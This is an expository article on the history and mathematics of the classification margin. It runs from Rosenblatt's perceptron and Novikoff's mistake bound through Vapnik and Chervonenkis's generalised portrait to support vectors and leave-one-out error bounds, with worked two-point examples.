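# Why the margin matters for generalisation in classification, from the perceptron to deep networks

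## Linear classifiers, margins and error on new data

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and not spam. A learning algorithm builds the rule from training examples whose categories are already known. If the classifier gets all of these examples right, its margin is the distance from the nearest one to the boundary where the classifier's answer changes. Mathematicians used the margin in the early 1960s to analyse the perceptron, an early learning machine, and it is now also part of the theory of support vector machines, boosting and deep neural networks. Much of the interest in the margin comes from its apparent link with generalisation, meaning how well a classifier does on inputs that played no part in its training.

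The link between the margin and error on new data is easiest to study in linear classifiers. Each input is a vector x of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1. In an example from *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), the inputs are mangoes described by two numbers, colour and softness, and the label is whether the mango was good. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products to get w·x, and predicts +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The inputs with w·x = 0 form the boundary, which is a line when d is 2, a plane when d is 3 and a hyperplane in general. The weight vector w is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the positive side.

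A boundary of this kind always passes through the origin. To remove this restriction, textbooks usually add a constant b, the bias, to the sum. The course notes *Perceptrons* (2024) get the same effect by giving every input an extra number that always equals 1, whose weight serves as b, so no separate bias term is needed. This doesn't change which data sets a hyperplane can separate, but it slightly changes which hyperplane has the largest margin. As Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, b now counts towards the length of the weight vector, which it does not in the standard support vector machine.

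### Old data and new data

The training error is the fraction of the n training examples that the classifier gets wrong. The generalisation error is the probability that it mislabels a new example. Unlike the training error, this can't be computed from the data, because it depends on the unknown distribution that examples come from. Learning theory normally assumes that old and new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Hardt and Recht (2021) acknowledge in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that this assumption leaves out a lot, including that populations change and that some people decline to respond when sampled.

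Hardt and Recht also give a simple but useful identity. The error on new data equals the training error plus the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the two. This splits learning into two tasks, making the training error small and keeping the gap small. Either task is easy alone. For example, a classifier that answers +1 to everything has almost no gap but is nearly always useless.

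If a classifier is fixed in advance, its training error is usually close to its true error. The training error is then like the result of an opinion poll, and with 1,000 examples its standard deviation around the true error is at most 1.6 percentage points. But a learning algorithm picks its classifier because it does well on the training examples. The more classifiers it has to choose from, the more likely it is that one of them fits those examples by luck and has a training error well below its true error.

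A linear classifier with enough weights can fit its training set perfectly even when the labels are random. A training set is linearly separable if some hyperplane puts every example on its correct side. If there are no more examples than weights and the inputs are linearly independent, the equations w·x = y, one for each example, have a solution whatever the labels are, and that solution classifies the whole training set correctly. Even if every label were decided by a coin toss, a perfect separator would exist, but it would be wrong on about half of new examples labelled the same way. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) contains a recent instance. In its data model, each input includes a random component, and once that component ranges over at least as many dimensions as there are examples, the sample is separable with probability one for the observed labels, whether or not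 they match the true ones.

This freedom does not stop when the examples outnumber the weights. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, took n points in d dimensions, any d of them linearly independent, and counted how many of the 2ⁿ possible labellings a hyperplane through the origin can separate. The answer is

C(n, d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ].

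For n up to d, this number is 2ⁿ, which covers every possible labelling. At n = 2d, it is exactly half of 2ⁿ. When d is large, the fraction drops steeply from nearly all to nearly none around n = 2d, so Cover put the capacity of a linear classifier at two patterns per weight. Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometric theorem to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826.

Cover called a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both fit the training set perfectly would classify it differently. He showed that, for a randomly chosen separable labelling and d weights, the probability of ambiguity is C(n, d−1) divided by C(n, d). In high dimensions this probability stays close to one until there are two examples per weight, and it is still about a half at three examples per weight. So a perfect fit can leave the labels of most new points undetermined, even when there are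 too many examples for a perfect fit to be guaranteed.

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that if a class of models can fit arbitrary labels, low training error does not guarantee low error on new data, but it does not imply high error either. Deep networks are the standard example. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which networks reached near-perfect training accuracy on images with random labels. When trained with the real labels, the same networks did well on both the training images and new ones.

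Cover's count treats all separating hyperplanes alike. As he acknowledged, it ignores that real patterns tend to cluster by category and that training algorithms tend to place the hyperplane midway between the categories. The margin is one way to measure both tendencies.

### The margin

The signed example z = yx is the input x multiplied by its label y. A weight vector w classifies the example correctly exactly when w·z is positive, whichever label it had. A training set is then separable when some w has a positive product with every z. Geometrically, this means that all the signed examples lie on the same side of some hyperplane through the origin.

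The raw score w·z depends on the length of w, so a high score does not by itself indicate a confident answer. Multiplying w by 10 makes every score ten times larger but leaves the hyperplane and every prediction unchanged. Hardt and Recht make the same observation about algorithms that require a score of at least 1 on each example. Unless something penalises long weight vectors, this requirement excludes no separator, since any separator meets it after enough scaling.

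Dividing by the length of w, written ‖w‖, fixes this. Moving one unit straight towards the hyperplane changes w·x by ‖w‖, so an input x is at distance |w·x|/‖w‖ from it. For a correctly classified example, this distance is w·z/‖w‖. The margin, γ, is the smallest value of w·z over the training set when w has length 1. It is positive if w separates the data and negative if w gets any example strictly wrong. The margin of a data set means the largest γ that any w can reach.

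The margin γ still depends on the units of the data. Recording the inputs in centimetres instead of metres makes γ a hundred times larger without changing the problem. The radius R, the length of the longest input, grows by the same factor, so only the ratio R/γ is meaningful. This ratio is never below 1, because no input can be further from a hyperplane through the origin than from the origin itself. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, set R to 1 and replace γ with γ/R for the general case.

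If a separator has margin γ, shifting a training input by less than γ in any direction does not change how the separator classifies it. The hyperplane can also turn through any angle smaller than arcsin(γ/R) and still classify the whole training set correctly.

### Two points in the plane

In a two-point example, x = (2, 1) has label +1 and x = (1, −1) has label −1. Multiplying each input by its label gives the signed examples (2, 1) and (−1, 1). The squared lengths of the inputs are 5 and 2, so R² = 5. Several weight vectors separate the two points, and their raw scores are a poor guide to which one separates them by the largest margin.

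| Weight vector w | Raw scores on (2, 1) and (−1, 1) | Length of w | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 4 and 1 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| (10, 20) | 40 and 10 | 22.36 | 0.45 |
| (−1, 3) | 1 and 4 | 3.16 | 0.32 |

The weight vector (10, 20) has a lowest raw score ten times that of (0, 1), but its margin is less than half as large. It defines the same classifier as (1, 2).

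Among weight vectors of length 1, the largest margin is 1, and only w = (0, 1) reaches it. One third of the first signed example plus two thirds of the second equals (0, 1). For any w of length 1, the smaller of the two scores is at most their average with weights 1/3 and 2/3, which is w·(0, 1). The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the vectors are the same. With γ = 1, R²/γ² = 5.

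Geometrically, the segment joining the two signed examples is horizontal at height 1, and its closest point to the origin is (0, 1), so the largest margin is 1. For any separable training set, the largest margin is the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the signed examples, which is the smallest convex region that contains them. In *Margin in Abstract Spaces*, Ashlagi, Livni and colleagues (2026) use a version of this fact in much more general spaces.

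For a new input at (1, −0.4), the maximum-margin classifier (0, 1) predicts −1 and the classifier (1, 2) predicts +1. The new point lies 0.6 from the negative training input and 1.7 from the positive one. The data don't establish which prediction is right, though most people would side with (0, 1). With two examples and two weights, all four labellings are separable. If the negative training input had been labelled +1 instead, the largest margin would have been bigger, about 1.34.

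### Two losses that never reach zero

Training algorithms seldom minimise the training error directly. The error is a count, so as a function of w it is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, and its slope can't be used to decide how to change w. Hardt and Recht also note that minimising it is NP-hard, even for linear classifiers. Algorithms instead minimise a smoother loss that depends on the raw score u = w·z of each example. The two such losses that matter most for the margin are the exponential loss, e^(−u), and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)), where log is the natural logarithm.

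On the boundary, where the score u is 0, the exponential loss is 1 and the logistic loss is 0.69. When the classifier is wrong, u is negative, and the two losses diverge as u falls. The logistic loss becomes nearly linear, rising by about one for each unit that u falls, and is 5 at u = −5. The exponential loss there is 148, so a single badly misclassified example can dominate the total. For positive u, the two losses converge. At u = 1 the exponential loss is 0.37 and the logistic loss is 0.31, and at u = 5 both are 0.0067. Beyond that, both shrink like e^(−u) without reaching zero. Losses that decay this way are called exponential-tailed.

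Once w classifies every example in a separable data set correctly, making w longer raises every score and, because of that tail, lowers every loss. On the two-point data set, the weight vector (0, c) has a total exponential loss of 2e^(−c), which is 0.74 at c = 1, 0.013 at c = 5 and 0.00009 at c = 10. The total approaches zero but no finite w attains it, which Soudry and colleagues show for a broad family of losses. Ever longer multiples of (1, 2) also drive the loss to zero, so the limit does not single out the best separator. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore concludes that the direction of w is what to study, since its length has no final value.

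### The question

There are two reasons to doubt that a large margin on the training data means few errors on new data. The margin is computed from the same training set, and, as just shown, fitting that set perfectly proves little. The margin also depends on how the inputs are measured. Stretching one coordinate but not the others may change which hyperplane has the largest margin.

A large margin is much harder to get by luck than a perfect fit. If w has length 1 and scores at least γ on every signed example, it also scores at least γ on their average, so the average must have length at least γ. If the labels are coin tosses, the signed examples largely cancel, and the expected squared length of their average is at most R²/n. With 10,000 examples, the chance of a margin above R/10 is therefore at most 1 in 100. This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, whereas a hyperplane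 with 10,000 or more weights can typically separate the same examples perfectly however the coin tosses fall.

Ashlagi and colleagues count margin-based learning among the few classical settings in which guarantees about new data do not depend on the number of parameters. The coin-toss calculation is much weaker than such a guarantee. It shows that a large margin is evidence that the labels are related to the inputs, but it does not show how often the classifier will be wrong on new data.

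## The perceptron and Novikoff's proof, 1958 to 1963

The perceptron began as a model of the brain. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a hypothetical nervous system in which a retina of sensory units sends impulses through random connections to a layer of association units, which drive the response units. Each association unit has a value, which is the strength of the impulses it sends. Units that are active during reinforcement gain value, making the same response more likely when the same pattern returns.

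Rosenblatt's *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) began the mathematical analysis with a simple perceptron that has only one response unit. This unit outputs +1 if the values of the active association units add up to more than zero, and −1 if they add up to less. The perceptron is therefore a linear classifier, in which the input x shows which association units are active and the weight vector w lists the value of each unit. Training changes only w.

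### Correcting only mistakes

Rosenblatt compared several training procedures, including error correction, which changes the weights only when the answer is wrong. The weight of every active unit then moves one step in the direction that favours the right answer. For signed examples z = yx, the rule replaces w with w + z whenever w·z is zero or negative. Counting a score of zero as a mistake lets the learner start from w = 0.

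Rosenblatt showed with a small example that adding z every time, instead of only after errors, can fail even when a solution exists. One stimulus activates units 1 and 3 and should get the answer +1, while another activates units 2 and 3 and should get −1. If the positive stimulus appears ten times as often as the negative one, eleven presentations leave the three values at 10, −1 and 9. The negative stimulus then scores −1 + 9 = 8, which is wrong, and further training makes it worse. Error correction reaches a solution, with values 1, −1 and 0, after only two changes.

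It was less clear that error correction always works. Adding z raises the score of the example that caused the mistake by ‖z‖², but it can lower the scores of other examples and so create new mistakes. It was not obvious that the corrections would ever end. In the preface to his book, Rosenblatt blamed the controversy over perceptrons partly on the lack of mathematical rigour in the early reports.

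The book's main convergence theorem is that if some set of weights classifies every stimulus correctly, and each stimulus keeps recurring, error correction finds such weights after finitely many changes, whatever the starting point. According to a footnote, Rosenblatt's original treatment was not a rigorous proof, and Block, Joseph, Kesten and others produced later versions. The proof in the book takes about five pages of matrix algebra.

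### What Novikoff set out to do

Novikoff (1963) wrote *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* to replace the earlier proofs with a short one. He wrote it at the Stanford Research Institute for the Office of Naval Research, which also funded Rosenblatt. The paper is largely the same as a talk he gave at a symposium in Brooklyn in April 1962, so most later authors date the theorem to 1962.

Novikoff called the theorem one of the most often re-proved results in the field. He wrote that its early statements were so cloudy that they made "reasonable men" doubt it was true. He found the later ones crisp but too long, and thought they missed the simple principle behind the result. They also referred to Rosenblatt's particular network, whereas Novikoff's proof applied to any single threshold element acting on weighted inputs. He hoped to end the series of refinements, but Lachlan (1964), in *A note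 on the elementary α-perceptron*, soon proved Rosenblatt's theorem by yet another method.

To connect the mathematics to the perceptron, Novikoff relied on a paper that Block had published in January 1962, which defined Rosenblatt's network exactly and restated his verbal theorem in terms of vectors. Agmon had studied similar correction procedures for systems of linear inequalities in 1954 and shown that they generally converge at a geometric rate. Novikoff learned of this work only after finishing his proof, and noted that none of Agmon's procedures was identical to the perceptron's.

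### The proof

The modern version of the argument starts from w = 0 and compares two bounds on the length of w after k corrections. Let u be a weight vector of length 1 that separates the data with margin γ, so that u·z is at least γ for every signed example z. The vector u appears only in the analysis, not in the learning algorithm. Let R be the radius of the data.

Each correction adds some signed example z to w, so it raises u·w by u·z, which is at least γ. After k corrections, u·w is at least kγ. Since u has length 1, u·w is the projection of w on u and can't exceed the length of w. Therefore

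‖w‖ ≥ kγ.

The other estimate uses the fact that the learner changes w only after a mistake. The squared length after a correction is

‖w + z‖² = ‖w‖² + 2w·z + ‖z‖².

A mistake means that w·z is zero or negative, so the middle term adds nothing, and the last term is at most R². After k corrections, ‖w‖² is at most kR², which gives

‖w‖ ≤ R√k.

Together, the two estimates give kγ ≤ R√k, and hence

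k ≤ R²/γ².

The length of w grows at least in proportion to k but at most in proportion to √k, so the corrections must stop. If R/γ = 10, for example, the length of w is between 25γ and 50γ after 25 corrections. After 100 corrections both limits equal 100γ, so a further correction is impossible. If the learner also added correctly classified examples to w, the middle term could be positive and the upper limit would no longer hold.

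This is a mistake bound, a limit on the number of errors an online learner makes on a sequence of examples of any length. An online learner predicts the label of each example before seeing the true one. The bound assumes only that some u separates all the examples with margin γ, and the examples can come from any source. If the learner cycles through a fixed training set, it must eventually complete a pass without a mistake, and it has then found a separator.

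### What Novikoff proved and what came later

Novikoff's theorem states only that the corrections eventually stop. It includes neither a margin nor a formula for the number of corrections. His setting is slightly more general than the modern one, because the starting vector is arbitrary and an answer counts as correct only if its score exceeds a threshold θ. He assumed that some vector y scores above θ on every signed example. He then showed that, after k corrections, the squared length of the weight vector must grow at least like a constant times k² but at most like (2θ + M)k, where M is the largest squared length of an example. These bounds are incompatible for large k, which completes his proof.

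The margin is nevertheless present in his constant. When the starting vector does not point away from y, the constant is θ²/‖y‖², and θ/‖y‖ is a distance by which y is sure to separate the data. Starting from zero, choosing the best y and solving for k gives

k ≤ (2θ + R²)/γ².

Setting θ to 0 gives the modern bound. Hardt and Recht prove the case θ = 1, in which the learner also updates its weights on examples that it classifies correctly but with a score below 1.

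Mycielski (1972), in *Book Reviews*, a column of the American Mathematical Society's Bulletin, wrote the quotient out in full. He attributed the version with zero threshold and inputs of length at most 1 to *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Later authors have usually attributed the quotient to Novikoff's original paper. His theorem does not state it, but it follows from his inequalities with one more line of algebra. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, credit Novikoff with the first margin-based bound for the perceptron, while Ng (2003), in *CS229 Lecture notes*, credits Block and Novikoff jointly. Papert also has a claim to credit, since according to Hardt and Recht, he and Minsky traced a simple analysis to a paper he wrote in 1961. In his footnote, however, Rosenblatt complains of logical errors in an argument by Papert.

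Rosenblatt did give a bound on the number of steps, but it contains the margin in a less convenient form. In the notation used here, his bound for n stimuli and a start from zero is nR²/α, where α is the smallest squared length of any linear combination of the signed examples with non-negative coefficients whose squares sum to 1. Since γ is the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the signed examples, α lies between γ² and nγ². His bound is therefore never below R²/γ² and can be n times as large. For 1,000 nearly identical stimuli with the same label, his bound is close to 1,000, whereas R²/γ² is close to 1. Rosenblatt called his bounds "quite poor" as estimates of the actual number of steps.

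Novikoff thought a continuous version of the theorem might be more intuitive. A point that always moves at right angles to the line from the origin stays on a sphere. If it may also move slightly outward, its squared distance from the origin can grow, but only in proportion to time. If a point keeps advancing in a fixed direction at some minimum speed, its squared distance must eventually grow at least in proportion to time squared, so no path can satisfy both conditions for ever.

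The same reasoning works when some examples violate the margin. For any u of length 1 and any margin γ, Mohri and Rostamizadeh show that the number of corrections is at most (R/γ + √L)². L is the sum of the shortfalls of the examples that caused corrections, where an example's shortfall is how far its score under u falls below γ, divided by γ. If R/γ is 10 and the shortfalls sum to 4, the limit rises from 100 corrections to 144. When no separator exists, a learner that keeps cycling through the data never stops making corrections, so L keeps growing and the bound applies only to a sequence of a given length.

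### A run on the two points

On the two-point data set, u = (0, 1) has the largest margin, γ = 1, and R²/γ² is 5. The perceptron can therefore make at most five mistakes, and it makes two.

| Corrections so far | Signed example added | w | Projection of w on (0, 1) | Squared length of w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (1, 2) | 2 | 5 |

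Both scores start at 0, so the learner corrects w on the example (2, 1). The new w gives (−1, 1) a score of −1, so the learner corrects w again. The result, (1, 2), classifies both examples correctly, and the learner stops. Showing the examples in the opposite order leads to the same w.

The projection grows by exactly 1 per correction, the slowest rate the proof allows, but the squared length stays well below its limit of 10. The second correction leaves the squared length unchanged, because it adds 2 for the squared length of the new example and subtracts 2 because w·z was −1. The perceptron could make all five permitted mistakes only if every correction came from an example of the maximum length at right angles to the current w.

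The separator (1, 2) has a margin of 0.447, less than half of the best available. The perceptron stops at the first separator it reaches, and the proof gives no guarantee about its margin. The bound holds for every u that separates the data, and the u with the largest margin gives the lowest limit. Using the margin of (1, 2) would give a limit of 25 mistakes, which is true but less informative. *Online Learning* (2019) makes the general point that the best separator sets the bound. It also notes that multiplying every update by a constant learning rate does not change which mistakes the perceptron makes.

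A positive threshold improves the final margin. When a perceptron with threshold θ stops, every score is above θ, and Novikoff's inequalities imply that w is no longer than (2θ + R²)/γ. Its margin is therefore above γθ/(2θ + R²). This lower bound is a third of the best margin at θ = R² and approaches half for very large θ, but a very large θ requires many more corrections. On the two points with θ = 5, the perceptron alternates between the examples and makes six corrections instead of two. It stops at (0, 6), which happens to have the maximum margin.

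### Why no online learner can do better

An adversary who chooses the examples can force every deterministic online learner to make about R²/γ² mistakes. Kakade, in *Perceptron Lower Bound & The Winnow Algorithm*, gives a short proof. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, it works as follows:

1. The adversary takes 100 inputs of length 1, each pointing along a different coordinate axis, and shows them one at a time.
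2. After each prediction, the adversary announces the opposite label, so the learner is wrong 100 times.
3. The weight vector whose coordinates are 0.1 times the announced labels has squared length 100 × 0.01 = 1, and it scores exactly 0.1 on every signed example.

The data are therefore separable with margin 0.1 whatever the learner answered, and 100 mistakes is exactly the perceptron's upper limit. The inputs are at right angles to one another, so the labels already seen give no information about the next one. Randomising the predictions can at most halve the number of mistakes. *Bandit Multiclass Linear Classification* (2019) proves this for any number of classes, using random labels.

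A learner that has access to the whole training set, rather than one example at a time, can plan its updates. *Linear Separation via Optimism* (2020) describes a variant of the perceptron that finds a separator after a number of updates proportional to 1/γ instead of 1/γ². This speeds up training on a fixed data set but does not reduce the number of mistakes the adversary can force.

The adversary's construction requires R²/γ² dimensions because its inputs are perpendicular, and 100 perpendicular inputs, for example, require at least 100 dimensions. When there are few dimensions and the margin is tiny, other learners have much better guarantees than the perceptron. Halving algorithms keep track of all the weight vectors that still fit the data and predict so that each mistake rules out a large share of them. *Margin-Independent Online Multiclass Learning via Convex Geometry* (2021) reports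 that the best of them make on the order of d·log(1/γ) mistakes in d dimensions when R = 1 and γ is at most 1/d. With 10 dimensions and a margin of one millionth, that is about 140 mistakes, up to a constant factor, compared with a limit of a trillion for the perceptron.

The perceptron's bound does not include the number of dimensions. For example, adding a million coordinates that are always zero leaves R, γ and the bound unchanged. Novikoff stated his theorem for a space of finite dimension, but neither of his inequalities uses that assumption, and Mycielski stated the result for Hilbert spaces, which can have infinitely many dimensions.

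Dimension can still have an indirect effect. Adding a million coordinates of random noise would lengthen the inputs and so raise R. The margin can also shrink as dimensions are added. Vempala (2023), in *The Perceptron Algorithm*, constructs n examples in n dimensions in which the i-th signed example has −1 in its first i − 1 coordinates, 1 in the next and 0 in the rest. The perceptron classifies them all correctly only if each weight exceeds the sum of the weights before it. Since the perceptron's weights here are whole numbers, the last one must be at least 2ⁿ⁻¹, and each correction changes it by at most 1. With 20 examples in 20 dimensions, the perceptron therefore makes at least 524,288 mistakes before it separates them.

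## From training mistakes to error on new data, Moscow 1963 to 1974

Novikoff's theorem limits the number of mistakes that a perceptron makes on a sequence of examples, but involves no probabilities and gives no error rate for new data. Researchers at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control in Moscow soon added such a rate. Two laboratories there were competing to build learning machines. Mark Aizerman led one, and Vladimir Vapnik, a new PhD student, and Alexey Chervonenkis, a young engineer, worked together in the other. *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015) reports that the institute's director encouraged the rivalry.

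### Counting rules and measuring the gap

Chervonenkis (2015), in *Chervonenkis's Recollections*, describes what he and Vapnik could prove before they heard of Novikoff. In March 1963 they began to assume that training examples come independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. Their machine had a list of N rules, one of which was always right, and it discarded every rule that got a training example wrong. A rule with an error rate above ε gets n independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the probability that any such rule survives is below N(1 − ε)ⁿ. To push this down to a small δ, the machine needs about

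n = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. The number of rules matters only through its logarithm, but it has to be finite. The two therefore restricted the inputs to vectors of d binary features, which hyperplanes can divide in at most 2^(d²) ways. The number of examples needed then grows like d².

In autumn 1963 Aizerman talked about Novikoff's result. Chervonenkis remembered it as a limit of D²/ρ² errors, where D is the diameter of the set of inputs and ρ is the distance between the convex hulls of the two classes. This limit isn't quite right, because on the two-point data set D and ρ both equal √5, which would allow only one error, and the perceptron makes two. But D/ρ, like R/γ, compares the spread of the data with the gap between the classes. Aizerman's group showed "after some tricks" that of the order of D²/ρ² examples are enough for good performance on new data.

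Vapnik (1999), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, gives a version of the argument, which he credits to Aizerman, Emmanuel Braverman and Lev Rozonoer. The perceptron receives a stream of random examples and stops once its weights have gone long enough without a correction. After correction number k, the required run of correct answers is

m = (1 + 2 ln k + ln(1/δ)) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

Weights with an error rate above ε classify a run of this length without a mistake with probability at most δ/(2.7k²). Over all values of k, these bounds add up to about 0.6δ, so with probability above 1 − δ the perceptron stops with an error rate of at most ε. The number of examples it needs is also limited, because by Novikoff's theorem it makes at most R²/γ² corrections. With R/γ = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, the perceptron stops within about 26,000 examples.

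The two methods can give very different sample sizes for the same problem. Suppose each input has 100 features, each equal to +1 or −1, and the label is the first feature. Then R is 10 and γ is at least 1, so 26,000 examples are enough for the perceptron. The bound from counting rules is about 139,000 examples for the same ε and δ.

Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (June 1964) also proved in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition* that the perceptron is a special case of their more general learning method, so their convergence theorems apply to the perceptron too. Vapnik later wrote that Novikoff's theorem "actually started learning theory".

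Chervonenkis saw that Aizerman's result did not involve the dimension and allowed continuous inputs, but required a wide gap between the classes. His own result with Vapnik allowed an arbitrarily narrow gap, but depended on the dimension and required binary inputs. They soon realised that the dimension and D²/ρ² are "in some respect interchangeable". Limiting either one is enough for a good estimate, but with no limit on either, and no further assumptions, a good estimate is impossible.

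### The generalised portrait

By then Vapnik and Chervonenkis already had a learning method that looks for a gap, although they had designed it for another reason. *Early History of Support Vector Machines* (Chervonenkis, 2013) dates the start of this work to 1962. In *On a Class of Perceptrons* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1964), submitted in February 1963, they wanted a perceptron that would always find suitable weights if any existed. They believed that no earlier method guaranteed this, though Rosenblatt's error correction already did. The paper contains no bound on the error on new data.

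The generalised portrait of a class is a weight vector φ of length 1, paired with a threshold c such that φ·X ≥ c for every input X in the class and φ·Y ≤ c for every other input Y. Among the pairs that meet these conditions, the method picks the one with the largest c. All inputs in the 1964 paper have length 1, so the points x on the unit sphere with φ·x ≥ c form a cap. The largest c gives the smallest cap that contains the whole class and has no other inputs in its interior.

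Today's margin treats the two classes alike, but the portrait's boundary fits as tightly as possible around one class, and inputs from the other may lie on it. Gammerman and Vovk describe a more general version, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis considered in 1962 and published in 1968. It requires φ·Y ≤ kc, where k is a constant below 1, and drops the restriction to inputs of length 1. At k = −1 the two conditions combine into φ·z ≥ c for every signed example z, so the largest possible c is the margin γ.

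The two-point data set shows how much k matters. If (2, 1) is the positive example, the original method, with k = 1, gives φ = (2, 1)/√5. This is the positive example scaled to length 1, and the negative example has no influence on it. With k = −1, the method gives φ = (0, 1) and c = 1, which is the maximum-margin solution.

In 1973 Vapnik, Chervonenkis and their co-workers introduced the optimal separating hyperplane, which treats the classes symmetrically and has a free threshold. It lies as far as possible from the convex hulls of both classes. According to Gammerman and Vovk, Chervonenkis thought it suited two classes of about equal size, but that a portrait with k close to 1 was preferable for separating a small class from a much larger one, such as the letter "a" from the rest of the alphabet.

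### Extreme vectors and scalar products

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that φ is a weighted sum of the inputs that lie exactly on the boundary, which they called extreme vectors. The weights are zero or positive for inputs in the class and zero or negative for the others. If part of φ were at right angles to all the extreme vectors, it would add nothing to those vectors' scores. Turning φ slightly towards the space the vectors span would raise c without breaking any of the conditions.

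The machine in the paper therefore stores only the extreme vectors. When it later misclassifies an input, it adds that input to its memory, recalculates the portrait and deletes every stored vector whose weight has become zero.

Calculating the weights requires only the scalar products of pairs of inputs. Vapnik and Chervonenkis wrote down a system of differential equations that settles at the right weights, and drew an electrical circuit that behaves the same way. According to Gammerman and Vovk, they used this formulation because the institute had only analogue computers, and the easiest way to enter data was to calculate the scalar products by hand or with a calculator and adjust resistors to match. For 50 inputs with 1,000 coordinates each, this means entering 1,275 numbers instead of 50,000. The institute's first digital computers arrived in 1964, and the formulation lost much of its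 appeal until support vector machines combined it with kernels in the 1990s.

### The conditions for the maximum margin

In modern notation, the maximum-margin problem is to find the shortest w with w·z ≥ 1 for every signed example z. Any separator can be rescaled so that its lowest score is exactly 1, and its margin is then 1/‖w‖. The shortest w therefore has the largest margin, γ, and its length is 1/γ.

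The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions, are a general test for the solution of a constrained optimisation problem. In this problem, they require a weight αᵢ for each signed example zᵢ such that

- every score w·zᵢ is at least 1,
- no weight αᵢ is negative,
- w = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₙzₙ, and
- αᵢ is zero whenever w·zᵢ is above 1.

A support vector is an example with a positive weight. By the last condition, it lies exactly at the margin.

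Vapnik and Chervonenkis did not use the KKT theorem in 1964, but their conditions for the portrait have the same form, and their proof that only one vector can satisfy them carries over. Suppose w meets the conditions and v is any other vector that scores at least 1 on every example. Since w is the weighted sum of the zᵢ, w·v is the sum of the terms αᵢ(v·zᵢ), which is at least the sum of the weights. In the same way, ‖w‖² is the sum of the terms αᵢ(w·zᵢ). Here every example with a positive weight has a score of exactly 1, so ‖w‖² equals the sum of the weights. Therefore

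‖w‖² ≤ w·v ≤ ‖w‖‖v‖,

and w is no longer than v. The lengths can be equal only if v = w, so w is the unique solution. Since ‖w‖ = 1/γ, the calculation also shows that the weights add up to 1/γ².

On the two-point data set, the signed examples are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). Their scalar products with themselves are 5 and 2, and their scalar product with each other is −1. If both examples are support vectors, both scores equal 1, which gives two equations:

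5α₁ − α₂ = 1 and −α₁ + 2α₂ = 1.

The solution is α₁ = 1/3 and α₂ = 2/3, which gives w = (0, 1). Neither weight is negative, so all the conditions hold. The weights add up to 1, as they should for γ = 1. A third signed example at (1, 3) would have a score of 3 and a weight of zero, so it would leave w unchanged.

### From mistakes to errors

A mistake bound leads to an error rate by averaging. Imagine running the perceptron once through n + 1 random examples, and let M be the expected number of mistakes. Now pick a number r from 0 to n at random, train on the first r examples only, and test the result on the next one. The probability of an error is the probability that the full run has a mistake at step r + 1. All n + 1 steps are equally likely, so this probability is M/(n + 1). By Novikoff's bound,

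probability of error ≤ (expected value of R²/γ²) / (n + 1),

where R and γ refer to the whole sequence of n + 1 examples. If R/γ is at most 10, a perceptron with 9,999 training examples that stops at a random point is wrong on a new example at most 1% of the time.

Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm*, treat this rigorously, using a conversion that David Helmbold and Manfred Warmuth published in 1995. Stopping at a random point is an odd way to use the data, so Freund and Schapire combine all the possible stopping points in a vote. Each weight vector gets votes in proportion to how long it lasted. The error bound for the vote is twice the bound for a random stopping point, because the majority can be wrong only when at least half of the votes are wrong.

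Their bound also covers data that no hyperplane separates. Like Mohri and Rostamizadeh's later bound, it allows for examples that fall short of a chosen margin γ, but it uses the sum of the squared shortfalls. If that sum is S², the perceptron makes at most (R + S)²/γ² mistakes in one pass. The proof gives every example an extra coordinate that is zero for all the others. This makes the data separable without changing the perceptron's predictions during that pass.

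In Freund and Schapire's experiments with handwritten digits, further passes through the training set continued to reduce the error. The bound covers only the first pass, and they had no theoretical explanation for the improvement.

### Leaving one example out

Chervonenkis found a different argument in June 1966. Training on n random examples and testing on another is equivalent to drawing n + 1 examples, setting one aside at random, training on the rest and testing on the one set aside. The expected error after training on n examples therefore equals the expected leave-one-out error on n + 1 examples. Chapelle and Vapnik, in *Model Selection for Support Vector Machines*, call this estimate almost unbiased, because the learner is trained on one example fewer than the full set.

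For the maximum-margin classifier, only support vectors can cause leave-one-out errors. If an example has zero weight, the KKT conditions still hold without it, so removing it doesn't change w, and w classifies it correctly. In d dimensions, w can always be written with at most d support vectors, so the expected error is at most d/(n + 1). Chervonenkis finally had an estimate that depended only on the dimension and did not require binary inputs.

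Vapnik suggested not publishing the result because it was too simple and it was embarrassing that they had overlooked it. It first appeared in their 1974 book on pattern recognition, but it quickly led to a more general result. Chervonenkis replaced the single test example with a second sample as large as the first. On a fixed set of 2n points, the infinitely many hyperplanes produce only a finite number of different labellings, so the earlier argument about N rules works again. This gave the pair their first uniform bounds, which are guarantees that hold for every classifier in a class at once. They announced these bounds in a three-page paper in 1968. Bottou, in *In hindsight*, regards that paper as the true beginning of statistical learning theory.

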